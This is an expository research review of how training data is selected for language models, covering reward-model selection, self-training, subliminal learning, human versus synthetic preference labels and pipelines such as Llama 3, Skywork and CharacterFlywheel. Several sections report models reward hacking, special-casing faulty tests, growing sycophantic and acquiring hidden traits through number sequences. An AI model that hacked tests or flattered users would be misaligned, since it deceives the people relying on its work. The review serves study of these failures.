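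| Behaviour | Runs in which it fell, reward model choosing | Average change, in points | Runs in which it fell, no selection | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

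When the reward model made the selection, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000. That calculation treats the runs as independent, though, and five runs of the same model probably have a lot in common. The rise is also small compared with the average rate before retraining, which was about 78% across the study. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, which is not statistically significant.

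The first three rows look much the same with and without selection, so selection probably isn't what changed those behaviours. Training on a random sample of a model's own outputs should achieve very little, as noted earlier, but the unselected responses weren't a random sample. The researchers generated them by always taking the most probable next token, which exaggerates the model's most typical way of answering. Africa and Mani found that sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms. Training on typical answers could plausibly weaken a varied behaviour and leave a uniform one intact.

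Part of the difference in sycophancy may also come from the sampling, because most of the study's selection methods sampled responses more randomly.

### Mostly flat curves

The researchers also checked their own rule directly by sorting responses into tenths by score and measuring the rate of misbehavior in each tenth. Most of the resulting curves were nearly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. In one curve for a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56%. Even if the rate had risen steadily with the score over that range, picking the highest-scoring of three responses would have raised the overall rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

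Some of the changes were far larger. The same selection method reduced reward hacking in smaller models by an average of 28 points. Africa and Mani conclude that self-training itself is the main cause, because it shifts the model towards the style of the new responses whichever candidate is selected. Varying the number of candidates supports this, since one of their methods reduced reward hacking by 22% with one response per prompt and not at all with eight.

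This explains the large falls in reward hacking well, but selection could still have caused the rise in sycophancy. That rise was only 1.5 points, which could easily come from a slope too gentle to produce a 28-point change.

One curve did slope clearly, showing that an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters hacked its tasks less often in its highest-scoring responses than in its lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani describe this as consistent with amplification, but by their own rule it should lead to suppression.

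### Larger models and instruction-tuned models

With models of 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, whereas it had fallen in 58% of runs with smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These runs used the study's own methods for generating training responses, not the external reward model. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models hack more coherently, so the behaviour survives retraining. But they ran only one seed per combination and used different training settings for the large models, so size may not be the cause.

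Earlier training mattered too. With the study's own methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Most chatbot developers retrain models that have already had some alignment training, so their situation is probably closer to the instruction-tuned case.

Retraining also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, a behaviour that none of the methods targeted. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The cause could again be self-training rather than selection. A developer who measured only the fault they were trying to fix would have missed this increase.

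### Subliminal learning

So far, a careful reader could have found the trait in the selected responses. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
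2. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Some students acquired the teacher's preference. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). When both training and testing used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

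The effect was fragile. The researchers used LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. With Qwen's usual system prompt, wolves appeared in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when tested without a system prompt.

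Some preferences didn't transfer at all, including one for dolphins, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning. Africa and Mani planned to include the effect in their study but dropped it because fewer than a fifth of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference.

Calling the effect a LoRA artifact may still go too far. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found it consistently when they trained GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so experiments on open models can't explain those results. Even an effect confined to LoRA would matter, because many developers use LoRA.

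Filtering the numbers more strictly probably wouldn't help. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared numbers from teachers with and without a preference. Both kinds of teacher favoured certain numbers, such as those with consecutive digits, and no specific number accounted for the preference. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite removed the effect by ignoring, during training, the tokens where the teacher with the instruction and the model without it would have made different predictions. But a developer can do this only if they know how the teacher differs from the student.

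Subliminal learning is less of a concern when a developer samples responses from the same model that is being trained, using the prompt it will have later, because teacher and student are then identical. It matters more when the responses come from a differently trained version of the model, or from a model given special instructions that the student never sees.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

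Hidden instructions can have a stronger effect when the responses include reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

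The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem and picked honest ones. An LLM judge did most of the filtering, and the researchers searched the results and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code.

The outcome depended on the prompt paired with these examples in training. The model hacked less on new problems of the same kind when the researchers kept the instruction to pass the tests. When they removed it, the model hacked significantly more than before training, even though every answer it had learned from was honest.

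The reasoning that came before the code probably explains this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered that it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote the correct function. This reasoning is a natural response to a prompt that includes the instruction, but training without the instruction teaches the model to think about getting past faulty tests when nobody has asked it to, and sometimes it acts on the idea.

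Subliminal learning might also contribute, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples, reasoning that a purely subliminal effect wouldn't carry over to a different model. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before this training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

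The experiment was small and covered only one kind of coding problem and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of their explanation. They also say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The effect matters to developers who use a special prompt to get better responses and then leave it out of the training data, a common way to make a model behave as if the prompt were always there. In later work, Azarbal describes doing the reverse, generating responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them with a more tolerant one.

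### What filtering can and can't catch

Filters work well on faults that show up in the response and that an independent check can detect. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, examined 700 of its model's solutions and found cheating in 60, mostly code that returned memorised answers to the sample cases. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Keeping only solutions that passed would therefore have cut the share with any cheating from 8.6% to about 0.2%. The filter would have worked because the model couldn't see the hidden tests.

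Errors in the check itself are harder to find. Developers often discard coding tasks on which all of a model's attempts get the same result. But according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), this filter keeps the wrong labels that affect training, because they are in tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. The model's reward during training doesn't reveal them either, because it comes from the same faulty tests.

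A developer has to know what to look for to detect a trait that merely accompanies high scores. The simplest check is to count how often the trait appears in the selected responses and in random ones from the same pool. If it is clearly more common in the selected responses, the developer could exclude every response that has it, but in the opening example this would also throw away the best recipes. When the trait doesn't contribute to quality, it is better to edit the responses, such as by converting ounces to grams, so that the recipes can be kept.

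Counting won't reveal a preference hidden in numbers, or reasoning that is harmless with one prompt and harmful without it. Developers can reduce these risks by recording which model and prompt produced each response, and by training with the same prompt where possible. They also need to test the finished model for traits that nobody meant to change, which OpenAI failed to do for sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

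## Which source gives more for the same money?

A developer with $1,000 can buy a few hundred human-labelled preference pairs, or tens of thousands that language models have written and labelled. Comparisons of the two sources usually use the same number of examples from each, which hides the difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a Georgia Tech study, instead compares them at the same budget.

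The researchers trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs. The human pairs came from existing datasets, mainly Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference and the summary comparisons that OpenAI published in 2020. The researchers made the synthetic pairs in three steps:

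1. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took on a random persona and wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post.
2. The same model wrote two candidate responses.
3. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, acted as an LLM judge. It compared the two responses 32 times in random order, and the majority of its votes decided which one to mark as chosen.

By the researchers' estimate, a human pair costs about $1.30, a synthetic helpfulness pair 1.0 cent and a synthetic summary pair 1.9 cents.

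| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tried | not tried |

The study is only indirect evidence about data picked by a reward model, because an LLM judge labelled the synthetic pairs. The judge chose between two responses, whereas best-of-n selection usually chooses among 10 or more, which brings a larger gain in quality and a stronger winner's curse. A reward model would also be cheaper. Judging made up about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data because the judge wrote a rationale for each of its 32 votes, while a reward model only outputs a number. The price advantage should therefore hold for reward-model data and probably grow, but the quality of the resulting models could be quite different.

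### Early gains, then a ceiling

The researchers measured each model's win rate, meaning how often another LLM judge preferred its response to a reference response from the test set. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, the win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. More examples from the same small generator evidently made Olmo worse.

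Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data stayed close to the untrained baseline. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. Human summary data never caught up with synthetic data for any of the three models. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before training but only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. Its win rate recovered to 42% at about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800, and reached only 53% at 12,000.

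For helpfulness, each human pair improved the model more than a synthetic pair did. With two of the models, 10,000 human pairs beat any amount of synthetic data up to 98,000 pairs. But the advantage per pair was not large enough to justify the higher price of human data until adding more synthetic pairs brought little improvement. For summarization, human pairs were probably less effective even per pair, since synthetic data delivered most of its improvement with the first 5,200 pairs.

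### Reddit votes as human feedback

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit scores. A comment counts as chosen if it outscored another comment on the same post despite appearing later. Training on these pairs pushed all three models below their untrained baselines. Restricting the data to four well-behaved forums, requiring the winner to have at least about twice the loser's score, and keeping one pair per post didn't fix the problem.

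Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the votes, which go to jokes and comments seen early as well as to helpful ones, but an older result suggests that the votes aren't the whole explanation. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried the same dataset with the original preferences and with labels from a language model. After a correction for length, neither version meaningfully improved on SFT. If better labels don't help, the responses are probably part of the problem, because they are forum comments and a chatbot trained to imitate them will write in the same style.

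### Mixing by dollars

The researchers tested whether a mixture combines the strengths of both sources, using $13,000 per model and spending 95–99% of it on human data. The human share has to be this high because synthetic pairs are so cheap. Even spending only 10% of the money on synthetic data buys about 14 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one.

The mixtures almost never beat the better single source, and several did worse than both. Llama's summaries won 72% of comparisons with the best synthetic budget, 59% with human data alone, and 52–56% with the mixtures. Even the 99/1 split included $130 of synthetic data, and $100 of it alone had been enough for most of the improvement, so something about the combination hurt performance. The mixed models' summaries averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data and 213 for those trained on human data, so training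 had not simply blended the two styles. This result is a good reason not to shuffle two datasets together in proportion to their budgets, but it provides little evidence about assigning each source the examples it handles best.

### Which way could the study be biased?

Using an LLM judge for the final test probably favours synthetic data. If language models share tastes, a model trained on one judge's choices will please another judge more than it would please people. The researchers checked the evaluation judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, against two of themselves on 50 comparisons per task:

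| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% | 60% |
| First researcher and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second researcher and judge | 76% | 66% |

This is mildly reassuring, but with 50 comparisons each figure could easily be 10 points off. The prompts are more worrying because, for summaries, the labelling judge and the evaluation judge received nearly the same opening question, and both prompts played down tone. The synthetic labels therefore matched the evaluation criteria more closely than labels from 2020 could.

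The helpfulness test also favoured synthetic data. Its prompts came from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the generator had seen a sample conversation from that dataset as a guide to format and length. HelpSteer3 examples are nearly six times as long. Models trained on the synthetic data wrote shorter responses, though, so longer responses don't explain its success.

The generator was small, however, and a stronger one might well have raised the ceiling. But the price of one cent a pair excludes what the generator's developers had already spent training it on human-written and GPT-4o responses.

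The smallest human datasets may also have been too small for the training settings. A set of 76 pairs allows only about 10 updates in each stage, with 16 pairs per update and two passes through the data. A developer with so few pairs would do better to make more passes or start from a model that can already hold a conversation.

The $1.30 estimate for human data is probably too low. It comes from an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, and it covers only their labour. HelpSteer3, which had three to five annotators per pair, must have cost more. The conclusions were the same at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. The price for synthetic data leaves out labour, and for a $300 dataset, paying an engineer to build the pipeline could easily cost more than the data.

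None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the result at low budgets, where the price gap is about a hundredfold. The result at high budgets is much less certain. The human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and the human summary pairs were six years old. Those pairs may have failed to catch up more because of the old summaries than because of the human labels.

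### What one label costs

The price of human annotation varies widely with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers classified TikTok comments for hate speech, which takes seconds. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) priced the labelling of opinions in text. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents written by language models, mostly at an assumed rate of $125 an hour, and $1,000 for partner-firm lawyers.

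| Study | Human cost per example | Model cost per example |
|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 with GPT-5.2 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 for three annotators | up to $0.0025 self-hosted, about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.010–0.019, including the responses |
| *JudgmentBench* | about $16 | not given |

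At the lawyers' average price, $13,000 would buy about 820 judgments instead of 10,000. Model labels can also be expensive, as the GPT-5.2 Pro figure shows. Developers can also overspend by collecting too many votes per pair. In the Georgia Tech study, individual votes on helpfulness matched the final majority 92% of the time on average, so one vote per pair would have given mostly the same labels for about a twentieth of the price.

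### Changing only the labels

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the labels, though with models that are now very old. They took existing pairs of responses, kept the human labels in one version and had Google's PaLM 2 relabel the other. They then trained a reward model on each version and used each reward model for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators judged the results.

For summaries, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, neither model had a significant advantage. For harmlessness, evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.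 They too found no benefit from combining the two sources, compared with using human feedback alone.

So on these tasks a model's label was about as useful as a crowdworker's, and much cheaper. But the evaluators may have missed the same confident errors that the labellers did.

A newer comparison slightly favours human labels. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well models could reproduce the answers that people in 59 countries gave to the World Values Survey, a global poll. They trained five models on human-labelled and GPT-labelled versions of Anthropic's dialogue preferences. In most pairings, the model trained on human labels predicted the answers at least as accurately as the one trained on GPT labels. But most of the models were no more accurate than before this training, whichever labels they had learned from,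 so the advantage of human labels was mainly that they reduced accuracy less. This isn't surprising, since the 20 or so crowdworkers behind most of Anthropic's data can't have represented 59 countries.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often defend AI labels by citing their consistency. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six language models label 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The students agreed with each other on 77–80% of pairs, and the models agreed with each other on about 90–96%. One student agreed with DeepSeek V2.5 on 90% of pairs, more than with either of the other students.

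High agreement may be a good sign. If people make independent mistakes and models make few, a person will agree with a good model more often than with another person. But models that share a bias would also agree with each other. Five judges that always pick the longer response agree 100% of the time, even if the longer response is better in only 60% of pairs.

Studies that check LLM judges against an outside standard find that the judges share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given too, and so overrate models weaker than themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automatic judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other far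 more than three human annotators did, but the pattern they agreed on differed from the humans' judgment.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put a number on the problem. They used questions that many people had answered, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another, and asked how closely the judges' votes matched the split among people. As a yardstick, they calculated how far a few randomly chosen human answers would typically be from that split. The measure of error is

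error = the sum of (judges' share − human share)² over all possible answers

Suppose people split 60/30/10 among three answers. A single random human answer has an expected error of 0.54, and m answers have an expected error of 0.54/m. If all 32 judges choose the most popular answer, their shares are 100/0/0 and the error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The panel is therefore about as accurate as two human answers (0.54/0.26 ≈ 2), and adding a thousand judges with the same votes would not reduce its error.

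On three real tasks, answers from 32 different models were as informative as 2.3 to 3.8 human answers. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be as informative as at most about four. In the example, all the judges picked the majority's answer, so a developer who only needs to know which response most people prefer may lose little by using them. But the judges can't show whether 60% or 95% of people prefer it, and 32 votes from one model, as in the Georgia Tech study, should be even less informative than votes from 32 models.

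### Pairs that need no judge

The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams avoided paying for labels by pairing a large model's responses with a small one's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with much smaller models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They used the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, for which GPT-4o had scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced the chosen responses with those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rejected ones with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The table shows the results of training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different pairs.

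| Preference pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones, even though the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as capable as the model being trained. In another experiment, using SFT to imitate responses from older, weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of such responses raised it to 64.5.

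A small formatting experiment helps explain this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally used about six bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, so that almost every word became a heading. DPO pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, without setting a limit on the change. That is useful if the larger model's responses differ from the smaller model's mainly by being better. If they are also wordier, DPO may exaggerate the wordiness too.

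The gap between the two responses also has to be wide enough. Benchmark scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of good responses, since even the rejected ones were much better than the model could write.

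Without a judge, the Georgia Tech team's synthetic pairs would have cost about a hundredth of a cent each, so $100 would have bought well over half a million. But the models had mostly stopped improving with far fewer pairs, so cheaper pairs of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. Beyond the first few hundred dollars, a developer needs information that isn't already in the generator or the judge.

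### What people know that models don't

Human labels are most likely to supply such information when the right answer depends on the person. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or beat crowdworkers at fairly objective labelling, such as finding names in a text, but struggled with subjective tasks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the best labelling method, which combined language models with human help, reproduced 93% of the original human labels on objective preference pairs and 84% on subjective ones. Part of that gap is probably due to people disagreeing with each other rather than models lacking information.

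Users also know what they meant by their prompts, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call them the best experts on the responses. Because nobody checks users' work, Cai and Li propose showing each user responses from two models, or two versions of the same model. The difference between the models helps a statistical procedure estimate how carefully the user chooses, and the developer can then drop unreliable users. This wouldn't reveal when a careful user prefers an answer because it is flattering.

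Jian and colleagues' survey experiments give the clearest evidence of missing knowledge. More than 95% of Iraqis said they completely trusted their family, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the most accurate model tested, GLM-4-9B, predicted around 40% for both. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security, but Qwen2.5-72B, prompted in English to answer as a Jordanian, put all its probability on freedom. When prompted in Arabic, it put 79% on security, so it had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in English. An LLM judge with the same default would probably mislabel responses written for Jordanian users, even if asked 32 times.

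Most models became more accurate when the prompt included the same group's real answers to three related survey questions. With one method of choosing those questions, the relative variation in GLM-4-9B's accuracy between countries fell by almost half. Because the answers were not used as training labels, the experiment doesn't show how many labels a developer would have to buy. It does suggest buying them from people in the group the model is meant to serve, since another thousand labels from the usual crowdworkers might contain no information about a country such as Jordan.

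## How do developers combine the two sources?

In the Georgia Tech study, pooling human and synthetic pairs rarely beat using the better source alone. Most working pipelines instead link the two sources in a loop. Developers train a reward model on a fairly small number of human judgements, then use it to select from far more responses than people could read. Some of its selections are wrong, so the developers collect new judgements and repeat the process.

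### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta went round this loop six times to train Llama 3.

| Step in each round | What people decide | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting preferences | Annotators hold a conversation, pick the better of two responses at each turn and mark how much better it is | Two different models write the responses |
| Training the reward model | The annotators' choices supply the labels | Nothing |
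| Best-of-n selection | Nothing new, since Meta reuses the annotators' prompts | The latest chat model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks one |
| SFT | Meta's staff set the mixture and add a little human-written data | Models wrote most of the responses |
| DPO | The newest human choices decide which response is chosen | Nothing |

Meta trained its reward model on all the human preferences it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO, because those responses came from its best recent models and were closer to what the model being trained would write. In both cases it dropped pairs in which annotators saw little difference. Because DPO trains directly on human choices, it can also correct for the reward model's biases. For example, if the reward model has filled the SFT data with long-winded answers, DPO can make the model less wordy when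 annotators prefer shorter ones.

Meta's staff also read the data. In early rounds they found too many emojis and exclamation marks, and wrote rules to remove or change those examples. They limited how often overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" appeared instead of banning them, which makes sense because an apology is sometimes the right response.

Meta also filtered examples using two automatic scorers. It counted an example as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter. It also prompted an earlier Llama 3 model to rate general English examples out of three and code out of two, and counted only those with full marks as high quality. The two scorers often selected different examples, and Meta kept any example that either one selected.

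Suppose half of a dataset is good, and each scorer marks 40% of the good examples and 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, the three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Good examples kept | Share of kept data that is good |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer alone | 40% | 80% |
| Either scorer | 64% | 77% |
| Both scorers | 16% | 94% |

Accepting either scorer's picks keeps many more good examples. It also lets in 19% of the bad ones instead of 10%, but their share of the kept data rises only from 20% to 23%. Meta says it chose this rule because it had the best recall (the share of good examples found) on an internal test. That result was to be expected, because accepting either scorer's picks can't find fewer good examples than using one scorer alone. Meta doesn't report how many bad examples the rule let in, which is the figure needed to judge it.

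### Skywork's 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a pipeline in which people mostly check and guide the labelling. Its developer, Skywork AI, wanted better reward models, not a chatbot. It gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing some model-written text, and set out to find which labels were right. The first stage involved people:

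1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer would need.
2. Annotators verify a small set of pairs with the help of these descriptions. They can use search engines and chatbots, and must search the web to check facts, but they make the final decision themselves.
3. Skywork trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the human-verified ones.
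4. For each verified pair that the reward model gets wrong, a search finds the eight most similar unverified pairs. For pairs it gets right, the number depends on its confidence. It is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and Skywork combines their votes.

Skywork repeated this process eight times and ended with about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over nine months. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have produced roughly 100,000 labels, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

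The second stage needed no further human labels. Skywork trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. It then used this model, the best reward model from the first stage, and the language models to check the labels of the remaining pairs. In all, 26 million pairs passed and went into training.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that most of the improvement came from the human labels. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the score was 74.2 without human guidance and 79.0 with it. This gap may understate the value of human guidance, because the version without it seems to have used reward models from the guided version.

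How the annotators worked mattered just as much.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the descriptions from step 1 | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, chatbots and the full instructions | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each of the three conditions, and the sets themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points. So the ordinary way of collecting preferences, in which someone reads two responses and picks one, may have added nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that annotators miss confident errors, which people who look things up can catch.

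The best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Scores on such benchmarks are an unreliable measure of how useful a reward model is, so the training results are more persuasive. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the better of two older Skywork reward models.

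Label flipping can do harm when the model that finds the "wrong" labels is biased. Skywork asked people to check a sample of the pairs that its two reward models had marked for flipping, and the people agreed with the flip 92% of the time. They agreed only 60% of the time with flips proposed by two older reward models. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million rejects raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping seems to work well if the reward model was trained on carefully checked human labels.

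### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline whose data changed with every release, whereas Skywork cleaned a fixed collection. The pipeline produced 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally and released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

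Meta starts each update from recent conversations with real users. Software filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then compare responses by how engaging they are, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. Meta trains preference models (reward models for engagement) on the comparisons. It also trains models to predict users' next actions, such as continuing the conversation within 10 minutes or clicking a thumbs-up.

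For each prompt, a chat model then generates several responses, a model scores them, and the highest-scoring one enters the SFT dataset if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Meta rebuilds this dataset for every update. After SFT, Meta applies a small amount of DPO, mainly for urgent safety and style fixes, and then reinforcement learning.

A fixed score threshold for responses presumably discards too many long conversations, because Meta's preference model scored them lower whatever their quality. Meta found this bias elsewhere in the project, when it looked for hard prompts by picking those with low average scores and got four times too many role-play and romantic ones. It switched to picking prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

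Meta measured each release with a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users got either the new model or the current one. It tracked breadth, roughly how often people used the characters, and depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight releases raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Better training data was only part of the cause, since the ability to generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in one test. The gains also came with weaker maths performance. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size.

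Version 12 was the exception. Its win rate against the previous version was 70.7% according to a preference model trained on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% according to a second model trained on internal conversations. Among real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had over-optimised against the first preference model, and Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and did better, but one failure is weak evidence for an exact number. The disagreement between the two preference models is probably a more useful warning sign.

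The models that predict user reactions learn to score flattery highly, because people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is saying goodbye and paying compliments. People also skip the button when the character asks a useful clarifying question. Meta therefore kept these predictors out of reinforcement learning and used two of them only to help rank responses for the SFT data. This reduces the bias toward flattery, but a response can still get into the dataset partly because it resembles a flattering goodbye.

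The A/B tests are stronger evidence than most in this field because they measure real behaviour, but they measure engagement, which Meta was also training for. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well with users in early tests, and a week of higher usage can't show whether people were better off.

### Mixtures in recent models

Nvidia combines the two sources in the reward model's training data for its Nemotron-Cascade models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists 82,000 preference pairs. Humans labeled the pairs from HelpSteer2 (about 10,000) and HelpSteer3 (about 36,000, excluding ties). Models generated the remaining pairs, about 36,000.

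Nvidia's generated pairs reverse Geng and colleagues' recipe of preferring a larger model's response to a smaller one's. Nvidia had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, gave the rewritten prompt to the stronger model, and used the answer as the rejected response to the original prompt. For example, a question about how long boiled eggs keep might become one about how long to boil them. The chosen response was the weaker model's answer to the original prompt. The reward model then can't succeed just by favouring the stronger model's polish, because its scores have to depend on whether the response answers the question. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers didn't work. The published ablations vary the size and type of the reward model but not its data, so it is unclear how much the generated pairs helped.

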